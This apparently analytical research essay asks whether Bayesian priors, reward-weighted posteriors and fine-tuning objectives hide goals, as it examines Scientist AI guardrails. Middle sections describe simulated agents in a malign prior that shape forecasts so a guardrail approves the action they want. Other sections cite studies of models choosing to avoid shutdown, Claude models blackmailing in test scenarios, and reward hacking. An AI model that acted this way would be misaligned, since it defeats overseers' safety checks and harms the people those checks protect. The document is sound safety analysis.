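The left side updates a prior that already contains the reward. The right side updates the honest prior and then applies the reward. For example, mud on the tires raises the shortcut's probability from 0.308 to 0.185 / 0.254, or about 0.73. Weighting the honest posterior of 0.4 by the roads' on-time rates gives 0.32 / 0.44, which is also about 0.73. A colleague with the altered prior would therefore overestimate the shortcut's probability whatever the evidence, even though nobody asks about punctuality.

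The swap test misses this. It holds the prior fixed, and the 0.308 is now part of the prior, so it stays at 0.308 when the roads exchange their on-time rates, whereas the conditioned posterior fell to 0.027. To make the probability respond again, we have to rerun whatever process produced the prior. Kenton and colleagues' rewired thermostat was similar, because only the thermostat together with its designers adapted to the change. For a prior, we have to ask whether its makers would have chosen different numbers if the consequences had been different. We can't tell from the number alone, since 0.308 could equally come from counting the trips of somebody who likes the scenery on the shortcut.

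The prior also limits the effect of a goal. Conditioning on the parcel arriving on time multiplies the odds of the shortcut by four, whatever the prior odds were.

| Prior for the shortcut | After conditioning on "on time" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.308 |
| 0.308 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |

With an even prior, only the on-time rates matter, and the shortcut gets a posterior of 0.8. Using 0.308 as the prior amounts to conditioning on punctuality twice. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood, which could keep a dangerous action out of a plan but also a true theory of harm out of a forecast.

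Bengio and colleagues avoid the zeros by requiring the prior to give every causal model a positive probability, but they set no minimum. Multiplying each model's weight by exp(r), where r is a bounded score for how welcome the model's predictions are, would keep all the weights positive. The random noise behind events could also stay independent, as their definition requires. Only their separate assumption that the prior is neutral rules out this reweighting.

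Some engineers already move a reward into a prior on purpose. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, work on systems that learn to act from recorded behavior. A planner proposes the next state g, and an executor finds an action a that leads there from the current state s. They point out that the executor is a posterior:

p(a | s, g) is proportional to P(g | s, a) × p_B(a | s),

where p_B is the behavior prior, meaning how often the recorded agents took each action. If several actions would reach g, this executor prefers the customary one. An and Zhou keep the likelihood and replace p_B with p_Q, a policy trained to favor valuable actions. They show that the new executor is also the unique optimum of a reward problem, in which each action earns log(p_Q / p_B) and departures from the old executor cost their KL divergence. At a temperature of 1, the reward update and the replacement of the prior give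 the same distribution, and higher temperatures give a prior between p_B and p_Q.

The method needs p_B and p_Q to cover roughly the same actions, since the ratio is useless where p_B is zero. In simulated mazes, the new executor earned more reward on average than either the original planner or the value-trained policy alone.

### Priors learned from people

A prior can contain goals even if nobody puts a reward into it. The driver's prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 may result from years of trying to avoid both lateness and mud, and a prior estimated from human behavior will reflect such aims as well as habits. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text by and about people who have goals, and some of that text is about AI systems that have goals.

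In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested how much that text matters. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text without most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then posed 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, that is useful for many goals. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

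| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Only the effect of the good examples carried over to the textbook questions. All the models then received the same further training for helpfulness and safety. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model that had read the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read the bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so a prior shifted toward bad behavior doesn't always make the final system worse.

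The experiment asked the model to choose between two written options, but didn't swap their consequences to see whether its answers would change with them. A model might pick the option that avoids shutdown because AI systems in stories do so. So the experiment shows that text changes the prior over goal-serving actions, but not that the model selects those actions for their results.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a motive in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models had to choose a ship for a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. The examples fit both motives equally well, so a Bayesian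 would keep the prior odds between them. When the charter and profit later favored different ships, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model maximized profit 92% of the time.

But replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favored the opposite motive greatly weakened the documents' influence, reducing the 90% to 13% and the 92% to 46%. Even weak evidence from each example could add up to a large effect. If each of the 164 were only 5% more likely under one motive than the other, together they would shift the odds by a factor of about 3,000. A trained network isn't an exact Bayesian, but its prior, like a Bayesian's, has the most influence where the data don't distinguish between the motives.

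Baines and colleagues also varied how much the model had to give up to follow the charter. The charter-trained model followed it consistently after the ambiguous examples, even when it had to give up more, but after the 164 profit examples it followed the charter less often as the sacrifice grew. The two versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking them about their motives wouldn't have revealed the difference.

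Researchers at Anthropic have used the same idea to reduce misalignment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute blackmail by Claude 4 models in test scenarios largely to gaps in safety training, where the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. Training on documents about the model's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related work, Anthropic combined documents explaining a model's intended behavior with examples of that behavior. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much. But documents don't always help. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring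 system, as compatible with good behavior. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

Scientist AI would record all such text as claims and stories. If asked what a typical AI assistant would do in one of these scenarios, it might honestly give the misaligned action a probability of 0.45, but only as a forecast about AI assistants. The experiments apply more directly to the early demonstration that may fine-tune an existing language model. New data could quickly override that model's learned prior where the two conflict, but might leave it unchanged elsewhere.

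### Agents among the explanations

Scientist AI's intended prior covers explanations of the world, not habits of action. A preference for short descriptions sounds free of goals, but Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even this could give influence to agents. His target was the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

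1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and the prior doesn't penalize them for taking a long time to run.
2. In some of those universes, intelligent agents with preferences will evolve.
3. The agents may realize that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make decisions, and that part of their own universe serves as a program's output.
4. They can then make that output match the other world's observations until an important decision comes up, and change it when a false forecast would serve them.

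Xu guesses that specifying a universe with agents takes 10 to 1,000 bytes. Any program that predicts all the circumstances of an important decision might need a million bytes, so making the prediction by simulating another universe could add little to the program's length, or even shorten it.

The stakes depend on how people use the forecasts. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical in which people ask a predictor what someone would write after thinking alone in a sealed room for a year. If people act on the prediction, whoever controls it also controls what they do.

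One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and later turns malign must be longer than one that stays accurate. Xu replies that the program needn't contain the change of behavior, because the agents inside it work out the strategy. Another objection is that agents with opposing preferences would cancel out each other's influence. They might, but the prior favors short programs so heavily that one simple universe could dominate a particular decision. The computation needed to simulate other worlds is a further obstacle, though universes with a lot of computing power might have enough.

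In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a more basic objection that he used to find persuasive. If correct reasoning with the universal prior still gives significant weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners may interfere, then we should take that possibility seriously too, and there is no attack. He has since partly changed his mind.

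No real system can run every program. Limits on computation would exclude many simulated universes, but they don't by themselves exclude strategic agents. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a prior limited to programs up to a certain length and running time keeps most of the universal prior's useful properties, including a bound on its total error.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that the universal prior makes only a limited number of wrong predictions about any sequence that a program can compute. This bound offers limited reassurance, because it doesn't restrict how much harm each error does. Agents who can make only a few false forecasts would save them for the decisions they care about.

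### Two explanations with the same past

The prior can also decide a safety question without simulated universes, as it did for theories A and B. Suppose again that two theories fit all past data equally well. Under the hazard theory, a proposed action has a 0.30 probability of causing a particular harm, and under the safe theory that probability is 0. A guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is at least 0.1.

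| Weight on hazard theory | Weight on safe theory | Posterior probability of harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.297 | blocks |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | allows |

Both posteriors are unique given their priors. The guardrail blocks the action only if the hazard theory has a weight of at least one third. If the prior halves for every extra bit, the guardrail therefore blocks the action only when the hazard theory is at most one bit longer than the safe theory.

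The log-odds guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is more sensitive. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.01 if the system withholds its answer, and under the safe theory, releasing the answer doesn't change that probability. With a weight of 0.1 on the hazard theory, release raises the probability to 0.039 and the log-odds by about 1.4. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the answer, as it would for any weight on the hazard theory above about 0.004. But if the safe theory were nine bits shorter than the hazard theory, the hazard theory's weight would fall below that level and the answer would still get through.

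A developer who wants the action approved could choose a description language in which the safe theory is short. Another developer might choose the same language for convenience. Only the first developer put a goal into the prior, but both get the same posterior and the guardrail makes the same mistakes, so neutral intentions are not enough to make a prior safe.

### The defense of a neutral prior

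Bengio and colleagues say that the prior should be "broad and epistemically neutral", and suggest one that favors causal models with short descriptions. Updating it would then reweight theories only by how well they explain the data, regardless of what effects deploying the result would have. They also expect mechanisms that could support a difficult, harmful course of events to occupy a small part of the space of models, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination.

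In an appendix, they address the worry that the posterior might itself be a malicious agent. Conditioning gives the posterior no objective concerning its own released answers, so it can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking the Predictor for its explanations. The posterior would also assign a high probability to harm from the agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious. A malicious process could still be hidden in the network's weights. They count that as a departure of the trained Predictor from the posterior, which training penalizes and their safety theorem is meant to cover.

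This works well if the hazard theory is about a malicious agent and has a weight of 0.99. With that much weight on the theory, the posterior probability of harm is 0.297 and the guardrail blocks the action. At a weight of 0.1, the plain threshold lets the action through, although a guardrail based on log-odds would probably still stop it.

The defense is weaker if the agent produces the safe theory's forecasts. Suppose these forecasts come from simulated agents of the kind Christiano described, and there are two possible actions, X and Y. The hazard theory gives each action a 0.30 probability of harm. The agents' theory, which has a weight of 0.9, gives the same forecasts except that it predicts no harm from the action the agents want approved.

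| Action the agents want | Probability of harm from X | Probability of harm from Y | Guardrail at 0.1 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.03 | 0.30 | X |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.03 | Y |

The weights are the same in both rows, but the permitted action changes with what the agents would gain. The posterior and guardrail together therefore pass the swap test for goal pursuit, even though the posterior has no objective of its own. A higher weight on the malicious explanation also makes the guardrail less cautious, the opposite of what the appendix predicts. The appendix assumes that the theory describes the agent's harms accurately, but here the agent chooses what the theory predicts.

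Bengio and colleagues have some further protection against this. Their causal models must use the same mechanisms for the future as for the past, which excludes a theory whose laws change on the day of the decision. But an agent's decision rule can stay the same while its behavior changes with the circumstances, so the requirement wouldn't exclude a patient agent. Their Explainer might also reveal that a forecast depends on simulated agents, but only if it found this theory and could put it into words.

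Even if harmful mechanisms are rare among the models, they need not have a small share of the probability, because a prior that favors short descriptions can give one short theory more weight than a billion long ones. The idea that a universe of scheming agents is the shortest explanation of anything we observe is entirely speculative, however. The prior's dependence on the description language is a more immediate problem, because it arises whenever two theories agree about the past and disagree about a risk.

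### What would settle the matter

The best remedy is data that the theories predict differently. Suppose people can run small, contained trials of the proposed action, and the hazard theory gives each one a 0.30 chance of a minor version of the harm. A single harmful trial would eliminate the safe theory, even if it started with a weight of 0.9. If the hazard theory started at 0.99, fifteen harmless trials in a row would bring the probability of harm just below 0.1. The two priors would then lead to the same decision because of the evidence.

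Defenders of universal priors make a similar point about the choice of language, since different versions converge as data accumulate. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, and defenders usually answer that it has computable approximations. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two replies conflict, because the approximations don't always converge. Trials also don't help if the harm can happen only once, or if a strategic agent behaves well until the real decision.

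In those cases, developers could compute the answer under several reasonable priors and withhold it if the guardrail's decision changes. They could also use the earlier guardrail that follows the most cautious plausible theory, but it can block useful actions, because somebody can nearly always construct a theory in which they are dangerous.

Whether anyone put a goal into the prior is a separate question, and easier to investigate. Developers could publish the description language and the rule for assigning weights before anyone knows which decisions the system will face. Outsiders could then swap the outcome labels, rerun the rule, and check whether the weights follow the outcome the developers prefer. Nobody can run this test yet because Bengio and colleagues have described the kind of prior they want but have not specified one.

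## Does the likelihood measure evidence or reward, and at what temperature?

A planning posterior has the factor exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, where r is a reward and β is a temperature. The driver example has so far used β = 1. To find out whether this factor encodes a goal, we need to know what r measures and how large β is.

### Why every temperature has one optimum

The weight exp(r/β) also solves an optimization problem. Suppose we want a distribution q over actions that earns a high average reward but stays close to the prior p. KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes

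E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p),

where E_q is the average under q and KL(q‖p) measures how far q has moved from the prior. Let the target be p*(a) = p(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes it sum to one. Three steps show that the target is the optimum:

1. Taking logarithms of the target and solving for the reward gives r(a) = β log Z + β log p*(a) − β log p(a).
2. Averaging over q gives E_q[r] = β log Z + β E_q[log p* − log p].
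3. The penalty is β E_q[log q − log p]. Subtracting it cancels the terms in log p and leaves

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).

On the right-hand side, q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p* and lowers the total otherwise. The maximum is therefore β log Z, and only q = p* reaches it. This holds for every β above zero, as long as Z is finite and positive. Dymetman (2026) derives the result this way, without calculus, in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*.

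In the driver example, r is log P(on time | road), the prior for the shortcut is 0.1, and Z is 0.26. At β = 1, the last two columns of each row add up to log Z, or −1.347.

| Probability of shortcut | Average reward | KL from old habits | Reward minus penalty | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.471 | 0 | −1.471 | 0.124 |
| 0.308 | −1.183 | 0.164 | −1.347 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.223 | 2.303 | −2.526 | 1.179 |

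Always taking the shortcut earns the most reward but pays a large penalty. The best compromise is the familiar 0.308.

### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Many companies fine-tune language models with this objective. People compare pairs of texts, and a reward model learns to predict which text they prefer. The language model then learns to write texts that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The Bayesian reading comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which treats the original model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the fine-tuned model as an approximation to the posterior.

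In one of their examples, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the target is exactly the original model conditioned on writing something inoffensive. Another example is a chatbot that must never swear. Its target gives texts with curse words zero probability and rescales the rest, as the colleague did with the clean tires.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this makes reinforcement learning the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Without the penalty, training pushes all the probability onto the few highest-scoring texts, whereas related methods that match a target distribution without maximizing reward work well. They may be right about why the training succeeds, but the target still shifts probability toward texts the reward model scores highly, whether we call it a posterior or an optimal policy.

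The mathematics is older, and Dymetman says language model researchers largely rediscovered what was already in the control literature. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, extends the Bayesian reading to supervised fine-tuning and to learning from examples in a prompt. Fan's general recipe combines a reference model with a "utility signal", which may be a log-likelihood or a reward, but Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" when r is a reward.

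*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents whose weights the researchers can't change because the model is available only through a company's online interface. The method runs several copies of the agent in parallel, and a small separate network predicts how much reward each copy will still earn. At chosen steps, the method drops some of the less promising copies and duplicates the better ones. With enough copies and accurate predictions, the remaining copies follow the posterior. In a simulated web shop, a set of science tasks and a crafting game, this worked better than prompting alone. With enough computing power, it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method that requires access to the weights.

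In the driver example, we would draw many roads according to the old habits and resample them in proportion to their on-time rates, which again gives 0.308. The model of the driver's habits never changes, so inspecting that model alone would not reveal the preference for punctuality.

### Turning the temperature down

The prior odds of the shortcut are 1 to 9. The reward multiplies these odds by 4^(1/β) because the shortcut is four times as likely to be on time.

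| β | Shortcut | Shortcut after the on-time rates are swapped | On-time rate before the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows without limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.053 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.027 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.007 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.0004 | 0.78 |
| approaches 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The optimum is unique in every row with a finite β above zero and in both limits. But the driver ignores punctuality in the first row and cares only about punctuality in the last, so we can't infer from a posterior's uniqueness how strongly it favors a goal.

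Uniqueness can fail when β is exactly zero, because the penalty disappears and only average reward counts. If both roads were on time with probability 0.5, every way of dividing trips between them would be equally good, and a system could break the tie in favor of some other aim, such as keeping the tires clean. With any β above zero, the system would keep its old habits and take the shortcut with probability 0.1. When there is no tie, the optimum at β = 0 is still unique, and it is the most goal-directed distribution of all.

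The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward, since only r/β enters the formula. Suppose the reward is the number of minutes saved, the shortcut saves five, and β is 5. The odds of the shortcut then rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the reward is measured in seconds instead and β stays at 5, the factor becomes e^60, or about 10^26.

A low temperature also magnifies mistakes in the reward. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores one bizarre answer 5 points above all the others, and the original model would give that answer once in a million times. The answer's posterior probability is about 1 in 6,700 at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 0.25. Both distributions are exact posteriors for the same prior and reward, and they differ only in temperature.

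### When the score is evidence

The same formula gives ordinary inference when r is the log-probability of the recorded data and β is 1, because exp(r) is then the likelihood. Replacing log P(on time | road) with log P(mud | road) changes the shortcut's target probability to the colleague's 0.4. The optimization still maximizes an average "reward", but the reward is now how well each road explains the mud.

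Here the exponent contains evidence, so a wrong temperature has a different effect. It makes the system too confident or too cautious without giving it a goal. At β = 0.5, the probability of the shortcut given mud is 0.8, because the formula counts the mud twice. At β = 2, it is 0.21, because the formula gives the mud too little weight. Both answers are miscalibrated, but neither changes if the roads swap on-time rates.

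*SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a network that proposes structures for probabilistic circuits, which are models built from sums and products that can answer many probability questions exactly and quickly. The reward is the average log-likelihood of the data. This average divides the total log-likelihood by the number of data points, N, so the penalty needs a coefficient of 1/N for the optimal policy to be the Bayesian posterior over structures.

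The experiments used a much larger coefficient, 0.01, with 16,181 data points, so all the data together carried only as much weight as 100 points would in Bayes' rule. Ju acknowledges that the trained policy is a heavily smoothed version of the posterior, which helps it explore during training. Strict Bayesians would also object that Ju fits each structure's parameters to the data before scoring it, instead of averaging over possible parameters.

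Still, the example shows that you can't tell from the training method whether a system infers or plans. Supervised learning on a fixed dataset of punctual trips led the road classifier to favor punctuality. SymCircuit uses reinforcement learning, but its reward measures evidence.

### Generative flow networks take any score

This matters for Scientist AI because its designers have considered using generative flow networks to sample and weight candidate theories, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025). Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors introduced these networks in 2021. A generative flow network builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given score.

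If the score of a theory is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data, the network samples from the posterior over theories. But the original application was molecule design, where the score was a reward. In one standard task, the score is a prediction of how well a molecule will bind to a particular protein. Researchers raise it to a power such as 4 or 10 to concentrate sampling on the highest-scoring molecules. In the terms used here, the reward is the logarithm of the score, and raising the score to the 10th power corresponds to a temperature of 0.1.

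*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) proves that training a generative flow network is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem that rewards randomness as well as high scores. The 2021 paper had shown this for cases where each object can be built in only one way. Other cases are harder because an object that can be built in many ways gets counted too often.

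For example, suppose one theory consists of parts A and B, which the network can add in either order, and another consists of part C alone. Both have a score of 1. Rewarding only the finished theories would give the first a probability of 2/3, because two paths lead to it. Tiapkin and colleagues add a reward of log(1/2) on each of those paths, which halves their weights and makes the two theories equally probable. With this correction, the value of any policy is log Z minus its KL divergence from the target, which is the earlier identity at a temperature of 1.

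*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) cites further papers on this connection, by Mohammadpour and colleagues and by Deleu and colleagues. It notes that these concern reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, not the standard kind, which maximizes reward alone.

The score and the rule for dividing credit among construction paths together determine a unique optimal network policy, whatever the score measures. If somebody added 2 to the logarithm of a theory's score because they liked its forecast, training would converge just as well to the distorted answer.

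### Are these posteriors beliefs about anything?

A defender of the argument from uniqueness might reply that only the version whose likelihood measures evidence should be called a posterior. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) support part of this reply in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, where they point out that the "posterior" obtained from exponentiated rewards generally has little to do with the probability that an action is the best one.

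Their example has one action that always gives a reward of 1, one unknown action that either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and many others that give slightly less than 1. The two possibilities for the unknown action are equally likely, so its average reward is 0. Suppose there are 100 actions, the slightly worse ones give 0.99, the prior over actions is uniform, and β is 1.

| Action | Average reward | Probability of being the best | "Posterior" from exp(average reward) |
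|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| The other 98 together | 0.99 each | 0 | 0.986 |

Nearly all the weight goes to actions that cannot be the best. An agent that followed these probabilities would also take a long time to try the unknown action, although one try would show which action is best.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, make the same criticism with a longer task, in which the agent must take many steps along a chain to learn whether the reward at the end is good or bad. Weighting by exponentiated reward makes the agent leave the chain about half the time at each step, so the expected number of attempts roughly doubles with every step added. *EUBRL* (2025) tries to repair the framework by adding a second yes/no variable for the agent's uncertainty.

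The criticism is correct for rewards that are just numbers. If someone rewards an action with 0.99, no event in the world has to have probability exp(0.99 − 1), and the optimality variable is a mathematical device. The driver example doesn't need that device, because "the parcel is on time" is a real event, and 0.308 is the correct probability that a parcel that arrived on time came by the shortcut. The probability that the shortcut is the better road is 1, but the counterexample doesn't depend on the two probabilities being equal.

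The other temperatures in the driver example also correspond to real events. At β = 0.5, the formula conditions on two independent parcels both arriving on time by the same road, and at β = 0.25, on four. A high temperature has the same effect as an unreliable report of success. For β = 2, the report could come from a clerk who correctly reports every punctual parcel but also reports two in seven of the late ones as punctual. The clerk reports "on time" for 6/7 of the parcels sent by the shortcut and 3/7 of those sent by the main road. Conditioning on that report doubles the odds of the shortcut and gives it a probability of 0.18, as in the table.

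The critics' preferred remedy, Thompson sampling, helps the defender even less. The agent picks each action with the probability that the action is best, given everything observed so far. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that this agent tries the unknown action half the time, so it soon learns that action's reward. Tarbouriech and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of actions and approximate the result when exact calculation is too hard.

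These are probabilities of a real but uncertain fact, and the prior and the data determine them uniquely (if we fix a rule for ties). They are also chosen to guide action. If the actions swap payoffs and the agent observes the swap, the probabilities change accordingly. Answering the objection therefore produces a posterior that is both a genuine belief and a better way to pursue reward.

### Which rewards amount to a condition

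The same question arises for fine-tuned language models. In *Interactions with other approaches*, a post based on their paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss whether fine-tuning on human feedback produces a predictor conditioned on some event or "some sort of agent". The driver example shows that a system can be both.

Some rewards correspond to a clear event. If a model earns a reward of 1 when a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise, maximizing the reward is equivalent to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. In the formula, this equivalence holds only as β approaches zero. At β = 1, the reward raises the odds of a cat by a factor of only 2.7, and at β = 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000. If the reward is instead the log-probability that a cat is present, β = 1 gives exact conditioning.

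The effect of rewarding images that people find beautiful is less clear. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, or a world where somebody is trying to please the raters. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some yes/no property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward, because it limits the size of the update. If all rewards lie within a range of width w, the update can't change any odds by more than a factor of exp(w/β).

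The KL penalty sets the strength of the update, and the post describes training without it as an infinite update. A commenter suspected that real training uses much weaker penalties than Bayes' rule would require, as if the model had seen each example 50 times. In the driver example, counting the same punctual parcel 50 times would raise the odds of the shortcut to about 10^29 to 1.

Real training may also fail to reach the exact posterior. Fine-tuned models often settle on one kind of answer and stop exploring others that would score equally well, whereas the exact posterior would keep all of these answers in their original proportions. Many developers also limit the distance from the original model by stopping training early instead of explicitly penalizing that distance. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal equivalence holds for early stopping, but cite experiments by Gao and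 colleagues suggesting that the difference may not matter much. In those experiments, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL distance, but didn't improve what the score was supposed to measure.

### What an inspection should look for

An auditor can't identify the score from the probabilities alone. The shortcut's probability rose from the prior of 0.1 to 0.308, which means its odds quadrupled. One punctual parcel at β = 1 could have caused this, as could evidence four times as likely on the shortcut or, at β = 2, an event sixteen times as likely on the shortcut.

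The auditor therefore needs the code that computes the score. For any hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible records must add up to 1. As a first check, the auditor can run the code on each possible record, calculate exp(r/β), and see whether the results add up to 1.

| What the code computes | Sum for main road | Sum for shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| log P(tires \| road), β = 1 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
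| log P(tires \| road), β = 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| log P(tires \| road), plus 2 for the shortcut, β = 1 | 1 | 7.39 |

The second row shows a wrong temperature, and the third shows a bonus. A large dataset has too many possible collections of records to list, but the auditor could check one record at a time, given the ones before it.

If the sums are wrong, the auditor can keep the records fixed and change only what somebody stands to gain from each hypothesis. If the score changes with the gain, it contains a reward. If it doesn't, the problem may be only a temperature that gives the evidence too much or too little weight.

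The score log P(on time | road) passes the sum check, since the probabilities of arriving on time and arriving late add up to 1 for both roads (0.2 + 0.8). The auditor therefore has to look in the delivery log to see whether the on-time arrival was recorded or only wanted.
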